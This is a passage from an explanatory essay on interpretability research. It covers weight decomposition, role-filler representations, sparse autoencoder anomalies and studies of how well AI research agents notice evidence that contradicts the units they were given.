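The choice of removals also matters for explaining a single prediction, because an explanation that uses a few pieces can predict the output correctly while misrepresenting how the model calculates it. In one example, the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547 after "< u , v". A search for pieces that suffice when everything else is simply absent produced a graph of only 14 pieces, which predicts ">" correctly but fails completely under adversarial removal. In a larger graph built to withstand adversarial removal, the pieces that carry the output of layer 1's attention were essential, and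 removing them from the real model lowered the probability to 0.015. By the simpler test, removing the same pieces from the graph left the probability of ">" at almost 1.

### Editing one piece by hand

If pieces of the weights are the right unit, researchers should be able to change a model's behavior by editing a piece. Bushnaq's team chose one that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They kept its reading direction and replaced its writing direction with the one that makes the model predict "o". The edited model tends to complete emoticons as surprised faces, with limited effects on other text.

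For comparison, the team trained a LoRA, a small low-rank change to the same matrix, learned from examples. With 947 examples, the LoRA disturbed other text less than the hand edit did. With only 10, it did better than the hand edit on nearby tokens but worse on text in general. The team calls its demonstration cherry-picked, since the model happened to have a few pieces devoted to emoticons. The edit shows that a piece can do what its label suggests, but it doesn't yet show a practical advantage, except perhaps where labelled examples are scarce or someone needs to understand the change.

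### What VPD leaves unexplained

The team is most concerned about how easily a stronger search breaks the decomposition. The KL divergence between the altered and original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would score at most about 11, so removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces is worse than making the predictions uniform. Some of this may be the harmless noise described above. Nobody knows how much robustness is enough, but the argument against splitting relies on having some.

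VPD's graphs of individual predictions also show how strongly one piece influenced another but not the function that connects them, so nobody could compute the output from a graph alone. It is still largely unknown what the pieces do together inside the MLP neurons, where the nonlinear steps occur. The team also says it has no principled measure of how simple a piece is.

### Roles and fillers

Another proposal from 2026 keeps activations but changes how their parts combine. If an activation vector is a sum of features for the concepts present, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" should produce the same sum. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* tests a solution that Paul Smolensky, one of its authors, proposed in 1990, in which each item (a filler) combines with its position (a role) by multiplication:

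h = W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, which gives a grid. Suppose cats is (1, 0), dogs is (0, 1), subject is (1, 0) and object is (0, 1). Ignoring the verb, adding the two filler-role grids for "cats chase dogs" gives a grid with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), while "dogs chase cats" gives rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Adding only the two animals' vectors gives (1, 1) for both sentences.

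To test this, the researchers trained a model built to have this form to imitate a network's vectors, then replaced the real vectors with the model's. This changed behaviour little, both in small networks that manipulate lists and in the seven language models they examined. They could also edit roles. When the input was "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" from the subject to the object, and the network behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

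An explanation using ordinary features could give each pair of word and role, such as cats-as-subject, its own direction. With 50,000 words and ten roles, that would take 500,000 directions, compared with 50,010 vectors for words and roles kept separately. The researchers also report that their imitation model handled "scientist" as a subject correctly after training only on sentences where the word had other roles, which suggests a general rule for combining words and roles.

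This is good evidence against treating every direction as an independent unit. It is weaker evidence about what researchers should search for in an unfamiliar network, because the method needs someone to propose the roles and fillers first. An SAE trained on such vectors might well learn a latent for each common role-filler pair, much like the latents for "the" in texts on particular subjects. The proposal is about how networks represent things and VPD is about how they compute, so both could be right.

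### Reasons to keep activations

Researchers have applied activation-based tools to far larger models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, while the largest model that VPD had decomposed by April 2026 was small enough to train from scratch for the experiment. Ordinary transcoders also give more consistent results than VPD across random seeds, and they are about as readable.

The new unit still involves directions. Each rank-one piece reads one direction in activation space and writes another, and Braun and colleagues note that their components imply more activation directions than there are dimensions. Bushnaq's team labels its pieces by looking at the texts on which they are active, as others do with latents. The new unit also links those directions to the weights that use them. The best argument for the switch is that every combination of pieces is a network with the original architecture, so the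 method can't introduce a calculation that the architecture doesn't allow.

### Anomalies as motive, theory as guide

The anomalies of SAEs led this group to look for another approach, but they weren't a reason to choose weights in particular. Other researchers saw the same splitting and errors and responded with nested dictionaries, curved surfaces or weaker claims. The idea of decomposing weights came from an argument about what a mechanism is and from the minimum description length principle. For more than a year, the main evidence that it could work came from toy models.

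The method changed after the team tried random removal on language models and only then saw the need for adversarial removal. In earlier work, stochastic decomposition had sometimes split pieces spuriously when the penalty on importance was too strong. The 2026 paper reports that this largely disappeared once the team stopped the training procedure from multiplying pieces by slightly negative numbers. By the definition used here, that splitting was a fault in the tool, and SAE researchers could say the same of some of their own anomalies.

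It is too early to say that researchers have accepted the change. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey co-wrote all three papers, and they report one separate project that applied the stochastic method to a single layer of GPT-2 Small. They expect larger models to reveal faults they haven't foreseen, and they say key parts of the method may need rethinking.

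## Would an AI research agent have noticed the same signals?

An AI research agent could miss an anomaly by never taking the measurement that reveals it. It could also take the measurement but fix the problem without changing the basic unit. Nearly every anomaly in this history had an easy fix of this kind, and human researchers tried many of these fixes before they questioned the unit.

### What appears in the log and what doesn't

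Any agent that trained an SAE would have had some of the signals in its results without looking for them. The training program computes the reconstruction error at every step because it minimises that error. Counting dead latents takes an extra line of code, and a histogram of firing rates also shows the dense latents and the near-dead cluster. To see feature splitting or disagreement between seeds, the agent would have needed a second SAE and a reason to match latents one by one instead of comparing two overall scores.

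Other signals appear only when someone reads examples. A network's loss doesn't show which neurons are polysemantic. Bricken's team understood the base64 latent only after decoding the strings that activated it. Absorption is even harder to see, because the evidence is a latent failing to activate on a word where it should. To find it, researchers needed a complete list of cases and a probe to compare the latent against.

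| Signal | What reveals it | Cheap repair that keeps the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Dead latents | A count in the training log | Restart them, or train them on the leftover error |
| Dense latents | A histogram of firing rates | Penalise or delete them |
| Reconstruction error | The training loss | Enlarge the dictionary or allow more active latents |
| Feature splitting | Matching latents across dictionary sizes | Pick one size and label its latents |
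| Disagreement between seeds | Matching latents across runs | Keep one run, or only the latents that recur |
| Polysemantic neuron | Reading the inputs that activate it | Write a vaguer label or a list of meanings |
| Puzzling base64 latent | Decoding the strings that activate it | Discard it as noise |
| Absorption | Asking why a latent is silent on a known case | Add an exception to the label |

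The easy fix for dead latents was also the right one, but deleting dense latents would have been a mistake, since some of them seem to regulate Gemma's confidence. Reconstruction error would also have misled an agent told to reduce it, because larger dictionaries kept lowering it and each step would have looked like progress. Gao's team found signs of a floor only by fitting one formula to many SAEs.

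The repairs to labels are more worrying because they hide the anomaly. "Cat faces, cat legs or car fronts" accurately describes InceptionV1's famous neuron, and "Words that start with S, except 'short'" describes latent 6510 better than the original label did. An agent assigned to write accurate labels could stop there, with nothing prompting it to ask why a network would contain such a part.

### Bad labels or bad units

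GPT-4's labelling of GPT-2's neurons is an early, large-scale example of this problem. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) assumed that the neuron was the unit to explain and automated the labelling. GPT-4 read excerpts of text along with a neuron's activation on each token, and wrote a short explanation. It then used the explanation alone to predict the neuron's activations. Each explanation's score measures how closely the predicted activations match the real ones, with 1 for a perfect match. OpenAI's summary of the project reports that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8, and that the vast majority scored poorly.

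A neuron can score low because its label is poor or because no single simple label fits it. In an invented example, one neuron responds to cats and cars, with activations of 8, 8, 0 and 0 on the tokens "cat", "car", "tree" and "the". No single simple label suits it, and the label "cats" predicts 8, 0, 0 and 0, which has a correlation of 0.58 with the real activations. Another neuron responds only to animals, with activations of 8, 8, 0 and 0 on "cat", "dog", "tree" and "the". If GPT-4 gives it the overly broad label "nouns", the prediction is 8, 8, 8 and 0, and the correlation is again 0.58, even though this neuron is a good unit that just needs a better label.

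OpenAI acknowledged that the problem could lie in the neurons or in the explanations. Neurons might represent many concepts, or single concepts for which people have no words, and GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than humans did. Scores rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations, and when GPT-4 thought of counterexamples and revised its explanation, which suggests that some of the explanations were bad. But scores also rose when the team trained the explained network with a different activation function, which changes the neurons themselves.

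According to the contributions list in Bills and colleagues, Leo Gao first noticed that the explanations were too broad, and he proposed and ran the experiments on finding directions. A year later he led OpenAI's work on SAEs. It's unclear from the list whether noticing the broad explanations led him to look for directions. An agent instructed to raise the average score would have had less reason to look beyond neurons, since better explainers and more revisions were already raising it.

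*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) checked the labels more strictly. It tested whether a neuron fires on all the inputs that mention its supposed concept and on no others, and whether it has the causal role that the label implies. Even the explanations GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates. The labels were therefore unreliable, but the cause could still be either poor labeling or neurons being poor units to label.

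Scoring a different unit with the same procedure helps separate them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) did this and repeated the test on random text instead of the texts that activate a latent most. Scores fell significantly on random text, but SAE latents still beat the baselines, especially in early layers. Single coordinates of the residual stream were no easier to interpret than random directions, as expected in a space without a privileged basis. An agent could easily run this comparison, but only if it already had another unit to compare.

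More recent systems automate the easier fix, revising the explanation. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, use several cooperating agents to separate a neuron's activations by meaning and refine an explanation for each meaning. These explanations match the activations significantly better than a single label does. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built an agent that tests each proposed explanation on 12 texts that should activate a latent and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. When the agent used Claude 4 Sonnet, a revised explanation beat the original for 83% of 60 latents. If very different explanations fit about equally well, the agent flags the latent as polysemantic and reports them all. It did so for a latent in Gemma 2 that seemed to respond either to code and equations or to technical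 scientific writing.

Flagging a latent as polysemantic is better than forcing one label on it, and a researcher who read thousands of these flags might well start to doubt that latents are the right units. But the system treats each flag as a fact about one latent. Its procedure has no step for deciding what share of latents would have to be polysemantic before latents stopped looking like the right units.

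### Scores that an agent would optimise

An autonomous agent needs a target, and in SAE research that would probably be the standard quality scores. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, a revised version of the study of random transformers mentioned earlier, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) show how easy it is to do well on some of these scores. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. A language model explained 100 latents from each SAE. To score each explanation, the researchers showed a language model texts with marked tokens and asked it whether the marks fitted the explanation.

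Trained and random models often scored about the same, and the gap was smaller in the larger models. In a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, the scores fell to near chance. So the scores reflect structure, but some of that structure comes from the text. Words occur sparsely, and a random network seems to preserve much of that sparsity.

Latents from trained and random models differed in ways the scores didn't capture. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens. In trained models, it spread more widely in later layers, which fits the idea that those layers represent more abstract things. Latents from random models mostly kept responding to one or a few tokens, even in later layers. An agent that compared only average scores would have missed this difference, although it is simple to measure once someone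 suspects that a latent for one word is too easy to explain.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six quality tests from SAEBench, the most widely used collection of benchmarks for SAEs. Two of them, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), failed badly. SCR starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as a dataset in which all the doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears after switching off the latents most associated with gender. TPP checks whether switching off the latents for one class damages the classifier for that class more than the classifiers for other classes.

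When the tests switched off 500 latents, the SCR and TPP scores both fell as training continued, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin also evaluated one finished SAE five times, changing only the random seed of the test. With 50 latents switched off, the average TPP score was 0.094, and two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 before a single run of each could reliably tell them apart. On artificial data with known features, SCR was negatively correlated with the SAEs' true quality when many latents were switched off.

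The other tests were better, but had trouble detecting the small differences researchers usually care about. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three random starts each. Only seven of 34 scores separated the variants clearly better than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other scores, a different variant scored best for each random start. An agent that tried each of four settings once and kept the best would often have been choosing at random.

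These problems affect people too, since human researchers have judged small changes to SAEs by the same scores. An agent could go wrong faster because it can try many more changes and keep the ones that score well by chance. Even perfect tests wouldn't solve the larger problem, because they rank one SAE against another and take latents as the unit. The audit leaves out SAEBench's absorption test because that test diagnoses one particular fault, which people had to find and name before the test could exist.

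### Agents that work with supplied parts

Researchers have begun to test agents on interpretability tasks. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) asked ten agent configurations to find the best latent for each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or reports of clinical symptoms. The latents came from public SAEs trained on two layers of Gemma 2 9B, with 131,072 latents per layer. Agents could run as many tests as they liked, writing their own texts and seeing which latents fired, before submitting one latent.

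The benchmark compares each choice with a latent that human curators selected. It scores how strongly the latent fires compared with the rest of the dictionary when the concept is present (rank), how well it separates texts with and without the concept (selectivity), and how much pushing the model in the latent's direction makes the model produce the concept (steering). The table gives averages over three runs for some of the agents.

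| Chosen by | Rank | Selectivity | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human curators | 100 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

Tan and colleagues found that agents often misread measurements of how strongly a latent fired, even when they had designed the right comparison. Claude Opus 5, for example, submitted a latent for Portuguese that had fired more strongly on an English translation (4.50) than on the Portuguese original (3.81). The same model did better when it looked for a latent for cats. One candidate fired at about 33 on sentences about cats, so Opus then tried "Copycat killer", which gave 44, and "Catalytic converter", which gave about 25. It concluded that the latent was detecting the letters "cat" and rejected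 it.

The latents submitted by Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna did not fire on an ordinary Portuguese passage about rain, but did fire on an English warranty statement. Absorption or a poor choice of latent could explain the missed Portuguese passage, but the agent loses marks either way. Since an agent has to submit exactly one latent, it can't answer that the dictionary has no single latent for the concept.

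In a related task, circuit explanation, an agent says what each attention head or MLP layer does. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on this task in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, using 84 small transformers. They knew the models' mechanisms because other researchers had built the models from short programs, then retrained them to look more natural. The agent observed one component at a time, proposed a role for it, intervened on it to test the proposal, and started again if the test refuted the proposal.

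Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly assigned one of five roles to 79% of the 163 components. Always choosing the most common role would have been correct for 44%. Gemini 3.1 Pro described 83% of the tasks correctly, while the small open model Qwen3 Coder did so for 25%. The stronger models usually formed sensible hypotheses, and most of their failures came in testing them. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but only 52% of its code runs worked, compared with 93% for Sonnet 4.6.

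In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 explain the components of six circuits that human researchers had already published. The agent averaged about 14 tool calls per component. It agreed with the published explanations about as often as the same model did when it received a fixed set of results and answered once, so letting the agent design its own experiments seemed to add little by this measure.

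In all three studies, someone else had already divided the network into units for the agents. The results show that current agents can be useful within such a division, but give no direct evidence about whether an agent would reject it.

### Evidence gathered and not used

Studies outside interpretability come closer to that question because they examine how agents respond to results that contradict them. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 25,000 agent runs in eight kinds of task, from molecular simulation to identifying unknown ions. The runs used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B, each with two scaffolds (programs that pass a model's requests to its tools and return the results).

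In 68% of the records analysed, the agent gathered a result and then didn't use it. It revised a belief because a test had refuted the belief in only 26%, and it ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in 7%. Agents ignored evidence less often in tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses (60%) than in routine workflows (82%). The model's measured reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, while the scaffold, the program around the model, accounted for 1.5%, so a better scaffold would probably not fix the problem.

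These percentages need some caution because Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the reasoning steps, and its errors affect the counts. Ignoring a result can also be reasonable if it is irrelevant. And nobody knows how often human scientists would ignore results if their every step were recorded, although judging by the history of interpretability, it would probably not be rare.

The failure is easier to locate in a study where the right answer is known. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) gave seven language models artificial organisms to study, each with 20 genes and one hidden fault. The gene names were invented, so knowledge of real biology didn't help. An agent could raise, lower or block genes and see how three visible traits changed. It first had to name the fault, then propose an intervention to restore the healthy traits.

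Every model was better at curing organisms than at diagnosing them. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each cured all 20 organisms of medium difficulty, but Opus correctly diagnosed only 11 and Sonnet only 7. A model can cure an organism it has misdiagnosed because changing a gene further along the chain can compensate for the fault without removing it. Relabelling a mixed neuron "cats or cars" is similar, since the description then matches the measurements but the cause is still unknown.

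Gogleva and colleagues could simulate every possible experiment, so they could rule out the obvious explanations for the agents' wrong diagnoses. In 53 of the 60 organisms, the available experiments were enough to identify the fault. Models that ran more experiments per session didn't diagnose better. Where other faults fitted the initial traits but an experiment could rule them out, agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions, usually well before answering. They still gave the right diagnosis in only 30% of those sessions.

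The team then showed the models records of completed experiments and varied how much help it gave them. When the models saw the two competing causes and what each predicted for every experiment, they only had to recognise which predictions the results contradicted, and they picked the right cause 88 to 100% of the time. When they had to work out the predictions themselves, accuracy fell to between 51 and 74%.

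That step matters a great deal for noticing anomalies, because a result is anomalous only relative to what the current choice of unit would lead someone to expect. Latent 6510's failure to fire on "short" looks unremarkable until someone reasons that a latent for words starting with S should fire there. Similarly, the error floor is surprising only to someone who has worked out that sparse directions should let the error shrink towards zero. Agents that struggle to derive predictions for 20 invented genes would presumably struggle at least as much with a loosely stated idea such as "each neuron stands for one thing".

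Agents also differ in whether they look for results that might refute their hypotheses. *FalsifyBench* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) tests this with a guessing game based on a classic psychology experiment. A player sees three items, such as a bat, a bird and a small primate, and has to find the hidden rule by proposing other sets of three and learning whether they fit. In this example the rule is "animals", but the items suggest "vertebrates". Proposing more vertebrates can't show the player that this guess is too narrow, so it has to propose something its own hypothesis excludes.

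Across 12 language models, those that proposed a larger share of confirming examples tended to win fewer games (rank correlation −0.78). GPT-5.2-Chat won 75% of its games, while the best model without extended reasoning won 41%. The small GPT-5-Nano won only 12%, even though it also used extended reasoning.

Polysemantic neurons have the same structure as this game. The label "cats" is narrower than what the neuron responds to, so testing more cats will never reveal that it also responds to cars. Absorption is the reverse, because the label "words that start with S" is broader than what latent 6510 responds to. Testing more S words can reveal the gap if "short" is among them. An agent therefore needs to test inputs both inside and outside its hypothesis, and reading the usual list of strongest examples does neither.

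### What speaks for agents

The best argument for agents is how much they can read. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that automatically explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost about $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Olah's team published its account of polysemantic neurons in 2020 without counting how many InceptionV1 had. An agent could have counted them in days, and the count would have been harder to dismiss than one striking neuron.

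Scale also makes gaps easier to find. Suppose a latent for words starting with S misses one in 50. An agent that tests 12 random S words will see no gap 78% of the time, but one that tests 200 will overlook the gap only about 2% of the time. Few people would check 200 words for each of thousands of latents. But the agent has to choose to test known cases instead of reading each latent's strongest examples, which would miss every such gap even across a million latents.

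Human researchers have also missed or dismissed many signals. Bau's team recorded only the best-matching concept for each neuron and described a neuron for white ellipsoids and jets as a generalisation. Bricken's team saw gaps in its Arabic latent in 2023 and reported them as rare. Researchers could have derived cross-layer superposition in 2022 from a formula they used every day, but they didn't identify it until 2024. An agent that noticed half of these signals on time would have done well by comparison.

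One agent has already caught a mistake in published work. Human researchers had labelled an attention head in Pythia 160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent built by Haklay and colleagues didn't find this pattern consistently, so the researchers checked the head on 150 texts. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The agent still lost marks because its explanation was compared with the human one. Any benchmark that uses experts' answers as the standard will give an agent a lower score for noticing what the experts missed.

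Newer models may well do better. The 25,000 runs came from models released in 2024 and 2025, and *FalsifyBench* found that reasoning models generally beat models without extended reasoning. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, agents' overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with their underlying models' positions on a general capability index, which suggests that agents will get better at searching a dictionary as models improve. They may not improve as quickly at using contrary evidence. Ríos-García and colleagues found that their stronger models formed more hypotheses and gathered more evidence than the weaker ones but connected the two in much the same way.

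### Searching an inherited vocabulary

More basically, current systems may be unable to invent a new unit at all. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, argue that AI systems search very well within concepts that people supply, but rarely decide for themselves that the concepts need to change. Cao and Yang call this the vocabulary gap. By their definition, a new concept is worth adding if its definition and all the explanations that use it are together shorter than the explanations without it. It should also make it possible to solve some problems that couldn't be solved before.

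For example, suppose a concept takes 50 words to define and shortens each explanation from 10 words to 6. Over 10 explanations, the total is 50 + 60 = 110 words with the concept and 100 without it, so the concept isn't worth having. Over 20 explanations, the total is 170 words with the concept and 200 without it, so the concept saves 30 words. An agent that labels latents one at a time would never see this benefit, because each label is longer if it has to introduce a new concept.

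Cao and Yang also describe a verifier gap, which is the difficulty of judging a new concept by tests designed for old ones. In interpretability, for example, a researcher in 2022 could have scored a method by the share of neurons with a recognisable meaning, as Elhage's team did for its modified activation function. SAEs don't change the neurons, so they would show no improvement on that measure.

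*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is an example of how agents inherit vocabulary. Its system designs and runs its own experiments on AI models, using a map of 13,000 studies and a library of 32 existing methods. It has produced apparently new findings. In one, a model's rate of unsafe answers to laboratory safety questions rose from 20.3% to 48.6% after it was trained only on safe answers from an unsafe model. In another, the system found attention heads in Pythia that seem to track what other people believe. Switching one of them off reduced the model's accuracy on questions about other people's beliefs from 86% to 34%.

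Researchers treated attention heads as a unit long before this system studied them. The system found new behaviour and new roles for known parts, but in the four case studies it didn't propose a new kind of part. A version built in 2020 would have had the methods of that time, such as feature visualisation and deleting single neurons, and most of them would have led it to study neurons again.

The argument is weaker for interpretability because the human researchers borrowed ideas too. Distributed codes go back to the 1980s, sparse coding came from neuroscience and signal processing, and Arora's team had used it on word vectors in 2016. Parameter decomposition combined existing ways of splitting matrices with the older principle of favoring short descriptions. *Mechanist* also searches a database of 43 million papers from 26 fields, more than any person could read, so such a system might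 be good at this kind of borrowing. It would still need a reason to search, which depends on whether it takes an anomaly seriously. Cao and Yang concede that programs already invent reusable concepts in narrow settings where someone supplies the tasks and the scoring.

### Why asking a current model proves little

Asking a current model to explain the cat-and-car neuron wouldn't test whether it could have noticed the anomaly itself. The model will very likely mention superposition, but it was trained on *Zoom In*, the toy model paper and years of discussion about both, so its answer would show only that it can recall them.

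This problem has already affected evaluations. Haklay and colleagues found evidence that Claude Opus 4.1 had memorised at least one of the six published circuits and could guess others from superficial cues without using the experiments. Khan and colleagues left two versions of the best-known circuit out of their benchmark for this reason. Telling a model to ignore what it knows is unlikely to help, since the wording of the question reveals the answer. For example, a prompt that mentions a "latent" with an "unexplained gap" points the model straight to the literature on absorption.

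#### A model that predates the discovery

A fairer test would use a model whose training data end before the discovery. For polysemantic neurons, that would mean training a capable model only on text from before about 2016. This would be expensive, and the training data would include much less code and no records of agents using tools, so the model might fail for reasons unrelated to its ability to notice anomalies.

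Absorption is a more practical case to test. The GPT-4o version that Ríos-García and colleagues tested dates from August 2024, a month before the paper that named absorption appeared. Researchers could give GPT-4o access to Gemma 2 2B, the public SAE and latent 6510, with a neutral task such as reporting how well the latent detects words that start with S. GPT-4o would have no internet access and would use only software from that time, because current SAE tools include tests with "absorption" in their names. Its training data probably covers the gaps in Bricken's Arabic latent, but the people who discovered absorption had also read about those gaps.

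The scoring should record separately whether the agent tested enough words starting with S to find one on which the latent doesn't fire, whether it recorded this as a problem, and whether it looked for the latent that fires instead. It should also record whether the agent then changed the latent's label, attributed the gap to training, or questioned whether the latent is the right unit. Some runs should use latents without gaps, to identify agents that report anomalies everywhere.

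GPT-4o is weak by the standards of late 2026, so its success would be informative, but its failure would reveal little about newer models. Researchers could avoid this limitation by saving today's best models and testing them on anomalies that people discover later. The results would take years, and someone would have to record when and how people made each discovery.

#### A network in which the supplied unit is wrong

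The other fair test, which doesn't depend on dates, is to build a network whose true parts are known and give the agent a tool that divides it wrongly. The organisms with invented genes are a good pattern to follow, because nothing about them could be memorised and the researchers knew which experiments could settle the question. The small transformers in Khan and colleagues' benchmark show that networks with known mechanisms can look reasonably natural. The new test would differ from that benchmark by giving agents the wrong parts instead of the right ones.

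The earlier example of cross-layer superposition, in which feature F looks the same as G in layer 1 and the same as H in layer 2, would work as a test. Suppose the three features are equally common and occur one at a time, and the agent has to predict which one is present using a tool that shows one layer at a time. With either layer alone, the best guess is right two thirds of the time, and a larger dictionary won't improve on that. The agent would change the unit if it combined the two layers to tell all three features apart, but settling for the label "F or G" would be only a minor repair.

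Controls matter even more here than in the test with an older model, because agents would soon learn to reject the supplied unit if it were always wrong. The test would need at least three conditions.

| Supplied unit | Tool | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Working | Keep both |
| Correct | Faulty, for example one that shrinks every activation | Repair the tool |
| Wrong | Working | Propose a different unit |

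An agent passes only if it can tell the three apart. Human researchers took years to do this for absorption, and they still disagree about parts of the reconstruction error.

Whoever builds the network has to think of the right unit first, so the test only shows whether an agent can recognise a mismatch that people already understand. A model that has read about cross-layer superposition might also guess the answer from the set-up, which is a reason to use unpublished mismatches. Human researchers should take the same test with the same networks and tools, because nobody has measured how often people keep the wrong unit when an easy repair is available. Without that comparison, a low score for the agents would be hard to interpret.
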